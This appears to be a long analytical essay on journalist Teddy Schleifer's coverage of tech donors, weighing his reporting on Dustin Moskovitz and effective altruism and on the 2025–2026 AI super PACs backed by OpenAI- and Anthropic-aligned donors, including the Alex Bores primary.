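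Soon after the meeting, Moskovitz and Tuna wrote at least one cheque for $929,000 to the Biden campaign. The limit on gifts to a candidate's own campaign was then $6,600 for the primary and general election together, so a cheque that large would have gone to a fund the campaign shared with Democratic Party committees.

Schleifer cited unnamed sources for the cheque and for his estimate that Moskovitz's real spending in 2020, including dark money, was probably closer to twice the $50 million. FEC filings can confirm a cheque to a party fund but not dark money, so the higher estimate depends entirely on how well his sources knew Moskovitz's finances. Moskovitz confirmed the meeting on the record, saying that he and Tuna had been excited to meet Biden and thank him for his work, but he did not mention AI in that quotation.

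Schleifer described Moskovitz as unlike any other very rich donor he had covered, highly intelligent and "almost hostile" to influence-peddling. Before committing $20 million to groups supporting Hillary Clinton in 2016, Moskovitz published an essay admitting that he and Tuna had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. They decided that doing as much good as possible meant using the tools available, and he later regretted starting so late. Schleifer objected more to the hesitation than to the spending. He wrote that Moskovitz sometimes seemed to shirk the civic duty he praised, a criticism that assumes billionaires with political goals ought to spend money on them.

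The paragraphs he posted do not mention that Moskovitz also had money in AI. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz was a major investor in the first funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Moskovitz's concern about AI may be entirely sincere, but a president discussing AI safety with him was also talking to an investor in an AI company. Schleifer's point about Bankman-Fried, that belief and business interest can coexist, also applies to Moskovitz.

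### Describing a belief without judging it

Schleifer was much less careful in conversation. On Tech'ed Up he described effective altruism as a philosophy about "catastrophic risks like nuclear war and AI apocalypse, blah, blah, blah". This is a poor definition because it leaves out work such as distributing malaria nets and the method of comparing causes. He had defined it better in the Flynn story, as using data and experiments to maximise positive change.

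He also said that Moskovitz and other younger tech donors were in Democratic politics to "stave off the end of the world", and that Moskovitz had backed Clinton because he thought Trump would bring it about. Bankman-Fried reasoned similarly. The writer Michael Lewis, quoted by Fortune (2023), recalled that Bankman-Fried believed the US government would have to help solve every big existential problem. Bankman-Fried saw Trump as undermining American democracy, so he put him on his list of existential risks.

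Schleifer seems to say "blah, blah, blah" when he expects the listener to know the rest, so it probably isn't scorn for the idea that AI is dangerous. Earlier in the same conversation he used the same words after mentioning gay rights and abortion access, and he ended his account of Bankman-Fried's crypto lobbying with "yada, yada". His host, Niki Christoff, was the one who called the effective altruists "doomers".

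These remarks don't show whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. He called himself "EA-sympathetic," but plenty of people like the movement's approach to charity and reject its fears about AI. His reporting covered who was paying to prevent a catastrophe, how much they gave and whom they got to meet, which a reporter can check against filings and witnesses. Whether the danger is real depends on technical evidence about AI systems, not on donors' motives.

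## At the New York Times: covering the AI super PACs

Schleifer joined the Times's politics desk on 3 June 2024, five months before the presidential election. According to the hiring memo, which Roush reprinted, he would be based in Washington and lead campaign-finance coverage until November. Rebecca Davis O'Brien, who had been covering the subject, could then concentrate on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign. Schleifer would also work closely with the business and technology desks long after the election, according to the memo, so he kept the billionaire beat and gained a much larger readership.

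### The Musk forecast

Schleifer said on the podcast Tech'ed Up that he doubted Elon Musk would ever give money formally, but by the time he joined the Times, his own reporting had contradicted that view. He had agreed with the podcast's host, Niki Christoff, that plenty of rich people do nothing in politics beyond posting on Twitter, and Christoff wondered whether Musk even voted. Musk later spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, most of it through a super PAC he had set up to help Trump. Schleifer could not have predicted this from filings in March, because they list only what a donor has already given.

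Musk was the extreme case of a wider rise in political giving by billionaires. The New York Times' *Billionaires Made 19% of Federal Election Campaign Contributions in 2024* counted more than $3 billion from 300 billionaires and their immediate families. Their share of contributions had been 0.3 percent before the Supreme Court lifted many limits on political spending in 2010. *Billionaires Buying Elections*, by Americans for Tax Fairness, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, counted $2.6 billion from the top 100 families alone, more than double the 2020 figure. Musk stopped giving for a while after his time in the Trump administration, but Fortune (2026) reported that he had resumed by July 2026.

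### Two funds for AI politics

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives started Leading the Future, a political fund devoted to AI, and announced $100 million for it. Fortune (2025) named its main backers as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund would support candidates of both parties who wanted light regulation. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Sledge (2026) wrote in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that such groups raise an enormous sum, use it to punish candidates who favour stricter rules, and give to allies and possible allies in either party.

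Late that year Schleifer reported, citing anonymous sources, that opponents of Leading the Future planned to raise $50 million for a rival. Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* summarised the story. A new 501(c)(4) group called Public First would collect money from donors it did not have to name and pass it to two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. The article linked the effort to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay; and Dustin Moskovitz, whose giving Schleifer had followed for years. A representative of Moskovitz told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it.

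The nonprofit, now named Public First Action, announced in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). That was more than its organisers had planned to raise.

Schleifer's story also mentioned allied donors "loosely tied to the effective altruism movement". Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the effective altruism framing, which has some basis because donors from the movement paid for much of the early work on AI risk. But Omidyar is better known for funding journalism and civic technology, and a person can want AI companies to test their models without having any theory of how to give to charity. The name had also become a liability after FTX. Schleifer's "loosely" was fair, but a label like that gets cruder as other outlets repeat it. Gizmodo repeated his phrase, then said effective altruists try to amass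 as much money as possible and use it to reduce harm, and listed Sam Bankman-Fried first among the movement's prominent members.

### Reading Leading the Future's filing

As a super PAC, Leading the Future has to name its donors, and Schleifer went through its FEC filing when it came out. The PAC had raised about $50 million, half from Greg and Anna Brockman and half from Andreessen Horowitz. FEC records cited by Gizmodo show that the Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in 2025.

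That was half the advertised amount. In October 2025 Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) had reported the group's announcement that it had raised $100 million, and Gizmodo had described the whole sum as already received. A committee can announce a pledge immediately, but it reports a contribution to the FEC only when the money arrives. More arrived later, and by June 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, had given $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

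The filing also showed that Leading the Future transferred some of the money to affiliated super PACs, which bought advertising under their own names. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of them, American Mission, spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. To find out who had paid for the ad, a voter would need both American Mission's filing, which lists money from Leading the Future, and Leading the Future's, which lists the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. Gober, who had been the chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC, won the nomination.

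Separate affiliates let the same donors reach both parties' voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, an affiliate called Think Big ran a campaign telling voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Another campaign told Texas voters that Gober was a "MAGA warrior". A voter who saw only one of these would have had no reason to suspect that the same network was running the other.

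Even so, this filing did not cover everything Leading the Future's backers were paying for. The network's 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors. It had about $50 million on hand at the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That is as much as the super PAC reported raising in the filing Schleifer read. Build American AI also admitted in June that an outside vendor had run anonymous X accounts for it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts, which no FEC filing would have revealed.

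### Would anyone learn who funded Public First?

Schleifer's claim that the public would never know who funded Public First looked wrong within a few months. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 and gave another $20 million in July. Filings that month showed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

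He was mostly right about the election money, though. Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either of the company's gifts to influence any candidate's election. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which buys election advertising. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, but the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit.

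Public First Action announced its $80 million in June, before Anthropic's second gift. About $60 million of that had therefore come from sources other than Anthropic, or $40 million if the group was already counting the second gift.

Anthropic's restriction also separates the company from the campaign less than it seems to. A nonprofit that receives $40 million for public education can save its unrestricted money for elections. Spending more on education also raises the amount a 501(c)(4) group can spend on candidates under the legal limit on its campaigning. Anthropic's gifts have this effect even if the company didn't intend it.

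The Times's February report on the first gift blurred this. Its opening, which Political Wire quoted, said Anthropic was putting $20 million into "a new super PAC operation". That describes the network fairly, but a reader would probably conclude that the $20 million was for campaign ads.

### A proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI?

At the end of May 2026, Schleifer published a long article about the hostility between the two networks. Goddard (2026) excerpted it on 30 May in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*. By then the networks had spent nearly $24 million and were promising more than another $100 million. Schleifer called the contest "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI, in a passage that Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* quotes at length.

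He supported the phrase with reporting that could not have come from a filing. An online summary of the article, *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War*, mentions cancelled ad purchases and candidates afraid of being caught between the two sides. One group was pressing members of Congress to keep their distance from the other. One refused to work with the other even in races where both nominally supported the same candidate, although groups that cared only about the outcome would have had some reason to cooperate.

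OpenAI replied on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. The company said that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

No filing contradicts the statement about donations, but the claim of distance is harder to accept. Transformer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy circles believed that he had also picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI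 is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat.

Both organisations rejected this. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI money, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and that Lehane had no current role. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If so, someone running part of the network did not make the distinction between the company and Brockman that OpenAI's statement depends on.

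The networks' policy positions are also evidence, though ambiguous. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards. Leading the Future then endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to work on preventing serious harm from their models, after spending millions against the act's sponsor. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. OpenAI may have influenced the network, or both may have noticed that voters wanted regulation.

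Andreessen and Horowitz are the main reason to doubt the proxy-war description. They were the largest funders, having together given twice as much as the Brockmans. Their firm has invested in OpenAI and so has an interest in its success, but the firm has its own long-standing objection to state AI laws, and by June its position was moving away from OpenAI's.

OpenAI's own staff did not support Brockman's side either. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that employees had donated to the side aligned with Anthropic. Transformer reported that staff had also challenged Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May. Schleifer had said at Puck that the most active donors tend not to be running companies, because employees protest, but Brockman donated while he was still OpenAI's president.

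Donors outside the rivalry also backed super PACs. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) listed super PACs funded by Meta and Google, and one started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. It also quoted Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the industry, who said the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition". *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms*, a Times report of 29 March, covered a third large group, Innovation Council Action, which has close ties to the Trump administration and said it would spend at least $100 million.

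Schleifer's phrase therefore describes well how the two networks behaved towards each other and where much of their money came from, but it is less accurate about who was in charge. The word "effectively" partly allows for this, though NPR's headline in June had no such qualifier.

The networks also weaken Schleifer's 2022 claim that it was a caricature to think tech donors cared mostly about tech issues. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-aligned political groups for the midterms. Schleifer had made an exception for people running very large companies, which covers some of these donors. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Leading the Future and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, so even they were not giving only to a single-issue group.

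### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had promised in 2025 to spend millions to keep him out of Congress. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13 million supporting him, and Larsen's super PAC added nearly $2 million. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

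By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent in all the year's primaries. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it was the only race in the country so far in which both sides had fought over the same seat. The word "war" may therefore overstate a nationwide rivalry that, as late as June, had led to a direct fight in only one district.

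The feud helps explain why the race became so expensive. Leading the Future had endorsed Bores's law before the primary and still wanted him to lose, so the dispute cannot have been only about the law's text. Defeating him would have warned other legislators, a tactic Fairshake had used. The group might also have wanted to keep Anthropic's allies from winning.

His supporters outspent his opponents, so his defeat doesn't prove that Leading the Future's money beat him. The network's other victories are also hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted Jessica Steinmann's primary win in Texas among the network's early successes. The network had spent $500,000 on her, but she also had Trump's endorsement.

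By May, the networks had spent nearly $24 million and promised to spend more than $100 million more. The primaries brought their total to $50.7 million. Sledge found that they then sharply cut their spending on congressional races, and that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending in the midterms had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared losing their jobs to AI. That is plausible, but Leading the Future, which spent mostly in safe seats, may have had another reason. A candidate in a safe seat will almost certainly be in Congress when it votes on AI, and may remember who helped. Either way, the November results are a poor test of the networks' power, because a win by a candidate who was going to win anyway doesn't show whether the money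 worked.
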